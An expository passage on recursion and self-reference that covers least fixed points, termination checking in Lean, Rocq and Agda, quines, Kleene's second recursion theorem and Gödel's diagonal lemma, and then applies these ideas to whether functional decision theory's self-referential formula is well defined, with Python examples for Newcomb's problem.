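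The Collatz step-counting recursion C has a total solution only if the conjecture is true, but it has exactly one least fixed point either way. This is the partial function that gives the number of steps for every starting number that reaches 1 and is undefined for all others. The definition is therefore valid without a proof of the conjecture, and the conjecture becomes the claim that this function is total.

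### Recursion without names

A program can repeat itself even in a language where no function may use its own name, as long as functions can take other functions as inputs. Consider

step(s, n) = 1 if n = 0, and n × s(s, n − 1) otherwise.

The definition of step never mentions step, but if we pass step as its own first input, we get step(step, 3) = 3 × step(step, 2), and continuing in this way gives 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6.

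A fixed-point combinator does this for any rule F. Let W be the function that takes an input x and returns F(x(x)), where x(x) means x applied to itself. If we apply W to W, the definition tells us to replace x with W, which gives

W(W) = F(W(W)).

So W(W) is a fixed point of F. The function that takes F and returns W(W) is the Y combinator, usually credited to the logician Haskell Curry. In languages that evaluate a function's input before calling the function, W(W) never finishes, because it becomes F(W(W)) and the computer must evaluate the inner W(W) first. Programmers avoid this by delaying the inner x(x) until it receives a number. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a separate result, shows that programs can use their own text in a similar way.

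The combinator can't supply a result that the equation itself doesn't determine. If F(p) = p, then W applies its input to itself, and W(W) turns into W(W) forever. Adam Mickiewicz University's *Working System*, a teaching notebook, runs this expression with a limit of 60 on the evaluation and gets "None". Simple type systems exclude W(W) from the start because they require a function's input to have a simpler type than the function itself, so no function can take itself as input.

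### Why no general test for termination exists

Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules out a test that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program would stop. Suppose someone had written such a test, halts(p, x), which always returns "yes" or "no". We could then write another program, contrary(p), which runs halts(p, p), loops forever if the result is "yes", and stops if the result is "no". If we run contrary on its own text, it stops exactly when halts returns "no" for that case, so the test is wrong.

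Running a program can confirm that it stops, but not that it never will. The approximations p₀, p₁, p₂, … have the same limitation, because a value missing at stage 1,000 may still appear at stage 1,001. A general test for whether programs stop would settle some open problems. For example, a program could compute Hofstadter's Q-sequence term by term and stop only if the rule refers to a position that doesn't exist. Applying the test to this program would show whether the sequence continues forever.

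A language designer could instead allow only programs that are certain to stop. Taylor notes that any restriction that guarantees termination destroys the language's expressive power. Suppose every program in a language stops, and list the programs that take and return a whole number as P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. Let d(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1. An ordinary computer can calculate d(n) by finding Pₙ, running it on n and adding 1, and this always finishes. But d differs from P₀ at 0, from P₁ at 1, and so on, so no program in the language computes it. The language also can't contain its own interpreter, since a program could then compute d by using the interpreter to run Pₙ on n and adding 1.

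### How proof assistants handle recursion

Proof assistants are languages in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and a proof there can itself be a program. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda restrict recursion, losing some expressive power, because unrestricted recursion would make their logic worthless. *Recursive Definitions*, in Lean's reference manual, explains that unrestricted recursion would permit the circular proof "proposition P is true because proposition P is true". If Lean accepted f(n) = f(n) + 1 as defining an ordinary function on the whole numbers, a user could subtract f(n) from both sides and prove that 0 = 1.

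Breitner's *Recursive Definitions in Lean* (2025) explains that Lean's logic has no recursive functions, so Lean has to translate a recursive definition into something the logic does contain. The simplest case is structural recursion, in which each recursive call works on a smaller part of the original input. In Rocq's manual, for example, a whole number is either O (zero) or S p, the successor of a smaller number p. Addition has two clauses: O + m is m, and S p + m is the successor of p + m. Rocq accepts this definition because p is part of S p. Agda's *Termination Checking* uses the same definition as its first example of permitted recursion.

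This kind of check depends on how the definition is written, so it can reject functions that do stop. Rocq's manual includes a version of addition called wrongplus that breaks down its second input but is declared to make its first input smaller. Rocq rejects it, but accepts essentially the same function once the declaration names the second input. Lean's manual has a countdown function that passes the check if it takes n apart by pattern matching, but fails if it tests whether n equals 0 and then subtracts 1. Lean can still use another method to prove that the second version stops, provided the test has a form that its automation can use.

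Division causes more trouble because it repeatedly subtracts one number from another. Slides from the TYPES 2025 conference show a version of division that calls itself on the result of a subtraction but still counts as structural, because the subtraction only removes layers from its first input, leaving a part of that input. *Well-founded Recursion using Equations*, a tutorial for Rocq (then called Coq), describes the syntactic test as practical and powerful but incomplete.

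If structural recursion fails, a user can supply a decreasing measure, and the system then relies on the recursion theorem for well-founded relations. For example, the definition of division in Lean's manual divides n by k by replacing n with n − k in each recursive call. It makes this call only if k is at least 1 and at most n, which ensures that n − k is smaller than n. In all other cases, including division by 0, it returns 0.

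McCarthy's 91 function is harder. Breitner (2025) reports in *McCarthy 91 function using partial_fixpoint* that Lean can't prove its termination on its own, and that supplying the measure 101 − n doesn't help. The termination proof uses values of the function itself, so the user would have to establish those values before Lean had accepted the definition.

Another approach is to add a step limit, called fuel. The function takes an extra whole number that falls by 1 at each nested call, and it returns "none" when that number reaches 0. The recursion is now structural, because the fuel always gets smaller. But "none" might mean that the computation never ends or that it needed more fuel. For example, with a limit of 60, a Collatz step counter returns "none" for 27, which needs 111 steps.

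### Partial definitions in Lean

Lean now also lets users define a function as a least fixed point without proving that it stops. Breitner called this feature brand-new in a 2025 talk. A user marks the definition with the keyword `partial_fixpoint`, and Lean tries to show that the definition's rule is monotone. The keyword works for two kinds of function.

Lean accepts some functions that may never stop. One kind returns an ordinary value and is tail-recursive, meaning that it returns the result of any recursive call unchanged. Lean's manual gives the example of find, which looks for the first whole number with some property by testing 0, 1, 2 and so on. If no number has the property, the search never ends, and a function that always returned 42, or any other number, would satisfy find's defining equation. Lean proves that at least one function satisfies the equation and defines find as an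 arbitrary function that does. It also accepts loop(x) = loop(x + 1), which never returns anything.

Lean's fixed-point construction for ordinary result types rejects f(n) = f(n) + 1, because the recursive call isn't the last step. An ordinary result type has no spare element to stand for "no value", so Lean uses some ordinary value w instead. A tail call passes w on unchanged, but adding 1 turns it into w + 1, which counts as a real result, so the rule is no longer monotone. Requiring tail calls also excludes some harmless functions, such as factorial in its usual form.

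The other kind of function returns an Option, which is either "none" or an actual result. "None" can stand for "no value", and recursive calls needn't come last. Lean accepts the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1 if it is written so that adding 1 to "none" gives "none", and f(n) is then "none" for every n. Lean also accepts the Ackermann function in this form without a termination proof. A user could define the 91 function this way too, and prove afterwards that it always has a value.

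For these functions Lean generates a partial correctness theorem, which applies to any result the function returns but doesn't guarantee that it returns one. To prove that every result has some property, a user assumes the property for the results of the recursive calls and proves it for the result of the whole definition. Lean's manual uses this method to prove that if a list search returns a position, the item at that position satisfies the search condition.

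All three systems also let users skip the check. A Lean function marked "partial" can run, but proofs can use almost nothing about how it behaves. Rocq has a setting that turns off the check for a particular definition. Agda has a TERMINATING label, which makes it assume that a function terminates, and a safer NON_TERMINATING label, which stops it from running the function while it checks proofs.

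These safeguards also depend on the checker having no faults. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. It was invalid, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The file exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, handled certain data types that refer to themselves. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and the Lean (2026) release fixed the bug the same day.

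### Infinite lists and productivity

Stopping is the wrong requirement for some programs, such as one that lists all the Fibonacci numbers. In a language that computes the elements of a list only on request, such as Haskell, a programmer can define the whole list from itself:

L = 0, 1, followed by L + tail(L)

Here tail(L) is L without its first element, and + adds two lists element by element. The third element of L is the first element of L plus the first element of tail(L), which is 0 + 1 = 1. The fourth is 1 + 1 = 2, and the fifth is 1 + 2 = 3.

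No input makes this recursion end, since L always refers to the whole of L. But the least-fixed-point method still works if we order lists by how much of them we know. We start with a list we know nothing about. Applying the definition once gives 0, 1 and then an unknown remainder. Each further application adds one known element, giving 0, 1, 1 and then 0, 1, 1, 2. The limit is the complete list of Fibonacci numbers.

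Instead of having to stop, a program must be productive, which means that it produces every element after a finite amount of work. For a list defined from itself, each element must be available before the definition uses it. Suppose we define L as 0, followed by L + tail(L), where tail(L) is L without its first element and + adds lists element by element. The second element then has to equal 0 plus itself. Every number satisfies that, and the program outputs 0 and then hangs. If we replace the 0 with 5, the second element has to equal 5 plus itself, which is impossible, and the program hangs at the same point.

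No general test for productivity exists either, so proof assistants again use a stricter condition that they can check. Rocq has coinductive types for endless objects, such as Rocq's type of streams, in which a stream is a number followed by another stream. A definition passes if every reference to itself comes directly after an element that it has already supplied. The equation for L fails this test, despite being productive, because the reference to L sits inside an addition. But we can define the same list through a function of two numbers:

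from(a, b) = a, followed by from(b, a + b)

This passes, and from(0, 1) is the list of Fibonacci numbers.

Altenkirch and Danielsson, in *Termination Checking in the Presence of Nested Inductive and Coinductive Types*, describe a type of program that combines both requirements. A stream processor reads elements from one endless list and writes to another. It may write any number of elements in a row, even infinitely many, but it may read only finitely many before it writes again. They say that Agda's termination checker enforces this, but add "perhaps" in a footnote because nobody had formally verified Agda's theory or implementation.

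A computation that never returns an answer can still be productive if we count its steps as output. *General Recursion via Coinductive Types* (Capretta, 2005) uses this idea to represent partial functions in a language where every program must either finish or keep producing output. Each computation is either a finished value or a step followed by another computation. A computation that runs forever is then an endless series of steps, each of which arrives after a finite time, so the language can define it without contradiction.

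An equation can have a unique solution without being productive. The equation s(n) = 1 + s(n + 1)/2 has only one bounded solution, the list of 2s, but a program that directly follows the equation never produces even the first element. Finding the list requires reasoning about the equation instead of running it.

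## How can a program contain a description of itself?

A program that has to reason about its own definition needs that definition as data, and being able to call itself doesn't provide it. A recursive factorial program can compute the factorial of 4 by calling itself, but it can't find the length of its own text that way. In *Recursion Theorem*, Hadzilacos (2025) imagines an instruction named GetSelf that gives a program its own code. The Turing machine, a simplified computer that theorists use to study what programs can do, has no such instruction. An ordinary program could read its own source file, but then it would depend on something outside its text, which someone might have moved or changed. The harder task is to obtain the text using only what the text contains.

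### The apparent regress

A text cannot contain a full copy of itself and anything else, because it would be longer than itself, so a program that contains its own description may seem impossible. A programmer who tries to write a program that prints its own text runs into this problem. The program `print("hello")` prints only the word hello. Putting that whole line inside a second print instruction gives a program that prints the first line but not the second instruction. Each further print instruction adds more text that the program fails to print.

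Programs that print their own text do exist, however. Douglas Hofstadter named them quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. The following three lines of Python adapt an example from *Universality and quines*:

```
parts = ['print("parts =", parts)', 'for part in parts: print(part)']
print("parts =", parts)
for part in parts: print(part)
```

Line 1 makes a list named `parts` that contains two pieces of text, exact copies of lines 2 and 3. The copies are in quotation marks, so Python stores them instead of running them.

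Line 2 prints "parts =" and then the list. Python displays a list with its brackets, commas and quotation marks, so the result is an exact copy of line 1.

Line 3 prints each piece in the list on its own line, this time without quotation marks. This produces lines 2 and 3, which completes the copy.

The program never contains a full copy of itself, so the argument about length, though correct, doesn't apply here. Line 1 contains lines 2 and 3 but not itself. Line 2 builds the missing part from the list when the program runs. *The Recursion Theorem* explains the method with an English instruction, roughly: write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes the instruction itself.

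### A program that reports its own length

Quining is the technique by which a program builds an exact copy of its own text and uses it as data. Printing is only one possible use. The following program counts its own characters:

```
a = ['t = "a = " + str(a) + "".join(a)', 'print(len(t))']
t = "a = " + str(a) + "".join(a)
print(len(t))
```

Line 1 again stores copies of the other two lines. Line 2 rebuilds line 1, joins it to the two stored lines and names the result t. This is the whole program without its line breaks. Line 3 prints the length of t, which is 102.

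`print(8)` is a much shorter program with the same property, since it has eight characters and prints 8. But its programmer had to find a number that fits before writing the program, whereas the number 102 appears nowhere in the longer program. The longer method also works for properties that nobody could find by trial and error, such as a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably with any change to the text. Writing a text that contains its own hash is practically impossible with a good hash function, but a program can easily rebuild its text and calculate the hash.

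### Kleene's second recursion theorem

In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that this technique works for every computable use of a program's text. According to Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Kleene stated and proved the result in two lines of a short paper. It concerns any computable rule Q(x, y) that takes the text of a program x and an input y. For every such rule there is a program p such that, for every y,

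the result of p on y = Q(p, y).

If Q(p, y) has no value, p never stops on y. For the length program, Q(x, y) is the number of characters in x. A programmer can therefore write Q as if the text x will be given as input, and the theorem guarantees a program p that does the same computation with its own text as x.

The proof needs a function S that takes a two-input program x and a value z, and returns the text of the program we get by fixing the first input of x at z. For example, if x reads a and b and prints a + b, then S(x, 5) reads only b, sets a to 5 and prints a + b. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, implements S by removing the first input from the list of inputs and inserting an instruction that sets it to z. S edits the text of x without running it, so S always finishes.

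Now let r be a program that computes Q(S(x, x), y) from x and y. Such a program exists because Q and S are both computable. Finally, let p = S(r, r). Then

p on y = r on (r, y) = Q(S(r, r), y) = Q(p, y).

The first step holds because p is r with its first input fixed at r. The second step follows from the definition of r, and the third from the definition of p.

In this proof, r does the same job as the list in the quine, though its definition can look like a trick. Moschovakis reports that when students asked Kleene about the proof, he replied that he just "fiddled around" with the assumption that S exists. The program p begins with a stored copy of r and uses it to calculate S(r, r), which is the text of p. The instructions for Q therefore occur twice in p, once as instructions to carry out and once inside the stored copy of r. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*,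 points out that a machine constructs its own description in the first part of its run rather than starting with one.

### What a program can do with its own text

If Q(x, y) is 1 when x and y are the same text and 0 otherwise, the theorem gives a program that recognises its own text and rejects every other. The theorem also makes recursion possible in languages without built-in recursion, provided they have an interpreter, which is a program that runs any program supplied as text. For example, let Q(x, 0) = 1, and for y ≥ 1 let Q(x, y) be y times the result of running x on y − 1. Then p computes factorials, even on a Turing machine, which has no built-in recursion.

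This can be very slow. Jones describes an experiment by Amtoft and colleagues in which computing n! this way made the interpreter interpret itself n levels deep, so the running time grew exponentially. They fixed this by adding to the language a symbol that stands for the text of the running program, much like GetSelf, and the running time then grew only in proportion to n.

Programs that calculate their own length are also useful in proofs. Call a program minimal if no shorter program does the same thing. Fenner proves that no program can list infinitely many minimal programs and nothing else. Suppose a program E did. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program R that calculates its own length, runs E until E lists a program M longer than R, and then does whatever M does. R is shorter than M and does the same thing, so M isn't minimal, which contradicts the assumption about E. It follows that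 no program can shorten every program as far as possible.

The theorem also works for several programs that refer to each other. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) applies this to two servers that must check each other's software before exchanging confidential data. Each server's hardware reports a hash of the software it runs, and the other server needs the correct hash to compare it with. If an engineer writes B's hash into A's program, A's hash changes. Writing A's new hash into B's program then changes B's hash, so the copy in A is out of date, and the cycle never ends. In Imamura's solution, both programs carry the same block of data, from which each can rebuild the other's text and calculate its hash. Imamura built a working pair in Python and another for Amazon's isolated virtual machines. In the second pair, each machine had to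 rebuild the other's entire software image from its source text, which made the calculation about 100 times slower than hashing the text alone.

### Where the theorem stops helping

All these calculations finish, because they use the program's text or, for factorial, its output on a smaller input. Suppose instead that Q(x, y) is 1 minus whatever x returns on y. Kleene's theorem still supplies a program p, and its output would have to satisfy

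p(y) = 1 − p(y).

No whole number equals 1 minus itself, so if programs return whole numbers, p never returns anything. If they can return fractions, 1/2 satisfies the equation, as it did for the Liar, and a program that always returned 1/2 would meet the theorem's condition for this Q. But the p that Kleene's proof constructs would still run forever. Suppose it stopped on y after n steps. During those steps it would have to build its own text, run p on y through an interpreter and subtract the result from 1. An interpreter needs at least one step for each step it imitates, so interpreting p on y would take at least n steps, and the whole calculation would take more than n, which contradicts the assumption.

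The constructed program also runs forever if the equation is p(y) = p(y), which any output satisfies, or p(y) = 0 × p(y), which only 0 satisfies. For all three equations, it computes the least fixed point, the function that is undefined for every input.

Hartley Rogers's version of the theorem shows the same limit. It guarantees that, for any computable way of altering programs, some program behaves the same before and after the alteration, even if its text changes. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) gives the example of numbering all programs and replacing each program n with program n + 1. Some program must then compute the same function as the next one on the list. But if the alteration adds 1 to every number a program returns, the only programs that behave the same afterwards are those that never return a number. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that the self-referential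 program halts.

### The name of an output and its value

The expression "the output of p on input 5" is a name, and the output it refers to is its value. Because p can build its own text, it can write this name down, store it or send it to another program, even if p never stops on input 5. In that case the name refers to nothing, like "the tallest person in the room" when the room is empty. To get the value, someone has to compute it or work it out by reasoning about p. If p, when run on input 5, always starts by running itself on input 5 and waiting for the result, it never stops.

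Some self-referential sentences can be evaluated from their text alone, while others depend on their own truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) gives an example of the first kind, "This sentence contains four words." It contains five, so it is false. To check the Liar or the Truth Teller in the same way, a reader would already have to know whether it is true.

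A decision procedure can therefore include the question "What would happen if this procedure returned 'one box'?" without an infinite regress in its text. Supporters of FDT appeal to Kleene's theorem to justify this. But if the procedure begins by running itself on the same problem to determine what it returns, it will never return anything.

A program can also search for proofs about itself. Fenner describes a program R that goes through all possible texts in order, looking for a proof, in some fixed formal system, of the statement "R never stops." If it finds one, it stops. R can construct its own text, so it can write this statement without running itself. Suppose the system proves only true statements. If it proved that R never stops, R would find the proof and stop, making the statement false. So there is no such proof, and R searches forever. The statement is therefore true, but the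 system can't prove it. The system can't prove that R stops either, because that is false.

### Self-referring sentences in arithmetic

Kurt Gödel reached this conclusion in 1931, before anyone had a general theory of programs. He assigned a number to every formula of arithmetic, so that statements about numbers could also be statements about formulas. The language of arithmetic has no word for "this sentence", but a construction closely parallel to Kleene's lets a sentence refer to itself.

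Let A be any property of sentences that we can express in arithmetic using the sentences' numbers. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence we get by putting the number x into formula number x has property A". Let k be the number of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k), which we get by putting k into formula number k. D is therefore true exactly when D has property A, and a system with enough arithmetic can prove this equivalence. The step from B to B(k) corresponds to the step from r to S(r, r).

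The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* notes that a formula's own number, k, can be put into the formula, but under the usual numbering schemes the resulting sentence, D, can't contain its own number. This is the same difficulty as fitting a full copy of a text inside itself. D instead contains k and a description of how to get from k to D.

If A is the property of having no proof in the system, D is Gödel's sentence, which is true exactly when the system can't prove it. Arithmetic can express this property because checking a proof is mechanical. If arithmetic could also express the property of being false, the same construction would produce the Liar sentence, which leads to a contradiction. Alfred Tarski concluded that no formula of arithmetic holds for exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A programmer can still write a program meant to return 1 minus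 its own output, and no contradiction follows because the program never returns a value.

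## Does functional decision theory need its own answer to compute its answer?

An FDT agent would never finish deliberating if she had to know her decision function's output before rating her options. The standard reply is that she needs only a name for the output. She can suppose that the named output is "one box", work out what would follow, do the same for "two boxes", and return whichever has the better outcome.

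### Timeless decision theory

FDT grew out of an earlier proposal called timeless decision theory (TDT). Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, gave a formula for it, which in tidier notation is:

choose the action A with the largest Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of the universe)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and the arrow □→ means "if the first were true, the second would be". The words "this computation" refer to the evaluation of the formula itself. Yudkowsky called the formula a "Godelian diagonal" because it refers to itself, much as Gödel's sentence does.

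The post begins with a problem for agents who draw ordinary inferences from their own choices. Suppose an agent must choose one of seven actions, A1 to A7, worth 1 to 7 respectively. She rates A7 at 7 and then considers A6. She reasons that she always chooses the best action and knows of one worth 7, so if she chose A6, it would have to be worth at least 7, when in fact it is worth 6. Her mistake was to reason backwards from a supposed choice to the ratings that would have led to it.

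Yudkowsky's remedy comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In a causal graph, arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. To work out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, we delete the arrows into it, set the value, and recalculate only what lies downstream. CDT applies this procedure to the agent's physical act, while TDT applies it to the output of her computation. Supposing that the output is A6 then implies nothing about how she rated A6, so the contradiction disappears. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast lies downstream of the output, so TDT recalculates it for each option.

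An agent needs this surgery to avoid false conclusions like the one about A6. Yudkowsky suggested that it may also stop an infinite regress, in which the formula has to model its own output to decide its own output. But the regress is a separate problem, which the agent avoids if she supposes an output instead of computing it, whatever method she then uses to draw conclusions.

An ordinary causal graph has no variable for the output of a computation, so Yudkowsky argued for adding one. Suppose a factory on Earth sets two calculators to compute 123 × 456, then sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. An engineer has inspected both completely but hasn't done the multiplication. She doesn't know what either will display, but she knows that the displays will match. In a causal graph, if neither of two variables affects the other, they must be independent once we have observed all their common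 causes. The engineer has observed every shared physical cause, yet the displays are still correlated for her. The graph therefore needs another variable, the result of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. Yudkowsky argued that the agent's act and the predictor's forecast likewise need a shared variable, the output of the agent's computation.

### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) approaches the problem from the position of a program that can read its own source code S and a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The program must choose an output string Y. Dai points out that "Run S" can't be the answer, because the question is what S should be.

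Dai's program instead asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S with X would receive Y, and so would any program that calls a different but logically equivalent procedure. The physical world can be treated as a program that contains such calls. S therefore carries a list of world-programs it cares about and a utility function U over the ways they might run. It returns the string Y with the largest

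Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

Here E₁, E₂ and so on are complete histories of how the world-programs run, and P_Y gives their probabilities if S returns Y. S can't find these histories simply by running the world-programs, because they would call S. It has to find the calls to itself in the programs' text and treat each one as returning Y.

Dai illustrates the method with counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the program for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the program $10,000 only if it predicts that the program would have handed over the $100 after heads. The program starts with $100 and learns that the coin has landed heads. If the predictor is always right, a program that pays ends with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. A program that refuses ends with $100 either way. S therefore pays. It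 does not set the probability of tails to zero after seeing heads, which is why people call Dai's proposal updateless decision theory (UDT).

With an imperfect predictor, S pays if returning "give $100" raises the probability of the $10,000 by more than one percentage point. To estimate that difference, S must examine the predictor's code. Dai assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and describes reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. The formula therefore specifies what S should maximise but not how S should estimate the probabilities.

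*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) describes TDT as a procedure that rates the possible outputs of "the very same computation" that is now running and returns the best one. An agent called Andy and the predictor's simulation of Andy are two instances of one abstract computation, so its output determines what both of them do. Yudkowsky postponed the formal algorithm because he wanted to add steps related to ratifiable choices. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to the chooser when she supposes that she has made it.

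### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares gave FDT the following definition:

FDT(P, G, x) := argmax over a in A of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

| Symbol | Meaning | In Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| P | the agent's probabilities, including those for mathematical facts | a 99% chance that the prediction is accurate |
| G | a graph of which variables depend on which | arrows from the function's output to the act and to the prediction |
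| x | what the agent has observed | nothing that bears on the choice |
| a, A | a possible action, and the finite set of all of them | "one box" and "two boxes" |
| V | the utility of the outcome | the dollars she receives |
| do(… = a) | set a variable to a and recalculate what depends on it | suppose that the function returns "one box" |
| E | the expected value | the average payoff under that supposition |
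| argmax | the action for which the expected value is largest | the action she takes |

FDT appears on both sides of the formula. On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the action the formula computes. On the right, FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is the name of a variable in the agent's model. The underlining means that the contents of P, G and x become part of the name. For example, if x is 3, Z followed by an underlined x is the variable name Z3. The formula therefore names FDT's output without using its value.

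Yudkowsky and Soares call this self-reference "harmless" for two reasons. First, an agent can have a variable for a value she doesn't know. Before she adds 6288 and 1048, for example, she can spread her probability over several possible values of the sum. Second, P can have a variable whose name contains P without storing a complete copy of itself. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, it can contain instructions for rebuilding P instead.

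An agent can also draw conclusions about her output without knowing it. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* describes an agent who faces her twin, one in a red room and the other in a blue room. She can't write out the complete record of her computation as part of that computation, but she can see that swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the record would give another valid record. So if the function returns "cooperate" in her situation, it also returns "cooperate" in the situation with the colours reversed.

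Levinstein and Soares build the formula in three steps, which make it easier to see where the self-reference comes from. They start with

U₁(a) = Σ P(MyAlgorithm(t) = a □→ s) · u(a, s)

where s is a state of the world, u(a, s) is the utility of doing a in that state, and t is now the list of inputs to the agent's algorithm. This formula doesn't mention FDT. Levinstein and Soares then restrict their attention to agents who follow FDT, which lets them replace "MyAlgorithm(t)" with "fdt(P, G)". Finally, they replace the arrow □→ with surgery on a graph. They summarise the result as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

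Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, likewise uses a separate symbol, δ, for the agent's algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. An adviser could use this version to rate the options of someone who always picks the alphabetically first act, and the calculation would involve no self-reference. FDT refers to itself only when the agent whose options it rates also follows FDT.

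### Two programs

Some programs really do need their own answer before they can give it. This one, written in Python, tries to solve Newcomb's problem by first finding out what it will choose:

```
def choose():
    forecast = choose()
    p_full = 0.99 if forecast == "one box" else 0.01
    one = p_full * 1000000
    two = p_full * 1000000 + 1000
    return "one box" if one > two else "two boxes"
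```

The first instruction calls choose, which starts by calling choose, and so on. Python stops after about a thousand nested calls and reports an error. With unlimited memory, the program would run forever.

The program's equation still has exactly one solution, "two boxes". Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whatever the forecast is, so no other answer agrees with its own forecast. Like the program for x = 1 + x/2, this one never finds its solution, and "two boxes" is CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem rather than FDT's.

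The next program follows the FDT formula:

```
def expected_value(model):
    if model["fdt()"] == "one box":
        return 0.99 * 1000000
    return 0.01 * 1000000 + 1000

def fdt():
    values = {}
    for action in ["one box", "two boxes"]:
        model = {"fdt()": action}
        values[action] = expected_value(model)
    return max(values, key=values.get)
```

The quotation marks around "fdt()" make it a piece of text, which the program uses as the name of a variable. The program sets this variable to "one box" and calculates a payoff of $990,000, then sets it to "two boxes" and calculates $11,000. It returns "one box" and stops. Without the quotation marks in the line that begins `model =`, Python would try to run fdt() there, and the program would fail in the same way as the first one.

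The loop ends because there are only two actions. With infinitely many, there might be no best one. For example, an agent who may name any whole number and will receive that many dollars can always do better by naming a larger number. The program must also calculate each expected value in a finite time, which it can do if there are finitely many outcomes and all the probabilities and utilities are fractions. If two actions tie, it needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the first one listed. Under these conditions, FDT's formula is well formed and its procedure halts with one answer. We don't need the recursion theorem to show this, because computing the right-hand side never requires a value of FDT.

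### The graph

The program would still halt if its graph were wrong. Suppose a programmer swaps the numbers 0.99 and 0.01 in expected_value. The expected value of taking one box becomes $10,000 and that of taking both becomes $991,000, so the program returns "two boxes". Nothing in the formula would reveal the mistake, because G is one of its inputs.

Levinstein and Soares give an example in which removing an arrow from the agent's graph changes the right answer. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The agent's output would then be correlated with the prediction, but the prediction wouldn't depend on it. Her graph should have no arrow between her output and the prediction, so supposing a different output doesn't change the contents of box B, and FDT recommends taking both boxes.

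Yudkowsky and Soares first considered a version of FDT without a graph. It used an operator called "true", which would adjust the agent's probabilities to a situation in which a given sentence was true. They couldn't define this operator, so they required the graph as an input instead. Pearl had worked out how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for graphs that include mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes FDT as formally incomplete for a similar reason, and treats TDT as the special case in which someone supplies the graph.

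Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and the same gap was one of his main complaints (*On Functional Decision Theory*, 2018). He also found that the paper conflates supposing that the agent performs an act with supposing that FDT outputs the act, and he recommended using only the second. That reading fits the formula, which sets the variable for FDT's output and lets the act follow. But it leaves open whether a graph can meaningfully represent what would follow from an output that the function doesn't have.

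### An agent who expects to take one box

An FDT agent who understands FDT can predict that she will take one box. She can also predict that the predictor has foreseen this, so she is 99% sure that box B is full. If she then held that probability fixed, taking one box would be worth $990,000 and taking both $991,000, so it may seem that she should change her mind and take both.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she never compares those two numbers. For her to take both boxes, the function would have to return "two boxes", and the predictor would then probably have left box B empty. The program makes the same comparison, since expected_value uses only the supposed output passed to it, not a forecast of what fdt() will return. Even if the agent were certain that she would take one box, the calculation would still give $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two.

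EDT has more trouble with certainty. To find the probability that box B is full given that she takes both boxes, an EDT agent divides the probability that box B is full and she takes both boxes by the probability that she takes both boxes. If she is certain that she won't take both, she has to divide by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an EDT agent who must choose between $1 and $100 and is certain that she will take the $1. She can't calculate the expected utility of taking the $100, so she takes the $1. FDT avoids this because setting a variable doesn't involve dividing by its earlier probability.

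Yudkowsky had earlier given another reason why predicting one's own choice needn't interfere with making it. A deterministic computation with a fixed input has only one logically possible output. But an agent who thinks she can guess her decision still doesn't know it as a logical fact if she allows even the smallest chance that further thought will change it. FDT's formula doesn't require this uncertainty, since it gives the same result for an agent who is certain.

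The reply shows that an FDT agent can, without contradiction, believe that box B is full and still leave $1,000 behind. It doesn't refute CDT, whose defenders would hold the 99% fixed for both options.

### Answers to other inputs

FDT sometimes requires an agent to have beliefs about what FDT would return if she had observed something else. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will take only box B on seeing that the box is full. If she sees that box B is full, CDT and EDT both add this fact to her beliefs and recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.

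An FDT agent responds to the observation by setting a different variable. Her model has one variable for what FDT returns if box B is full and another for what it returns if box B is empty. Since she sees that it is full, she sets the variable for a full box. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes on finding box B empty. She then reasons as follows:

- If FDT returns "one box" for a full box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresees this and that she receives $1,000,000. There is a 1% chance that she finds box B empty, and she then receives $1,000 with probability q. The expected value is $990,000 + $10q.
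- If FDT returns "two boxes" for a full box, there is a 1% chance that the predictor makes a mistake and that she receives $1,001,000. There is a 99% chance that she finds box B empty, and she again receives $1,000 with probability q. The expected value is $10,010 + $990q.

The "one box" output is better for every q from 0 to 1, so the agent doesn't need to work out what she would do if box B were empty. She takes only box B, even though she can see that both boxes are full.

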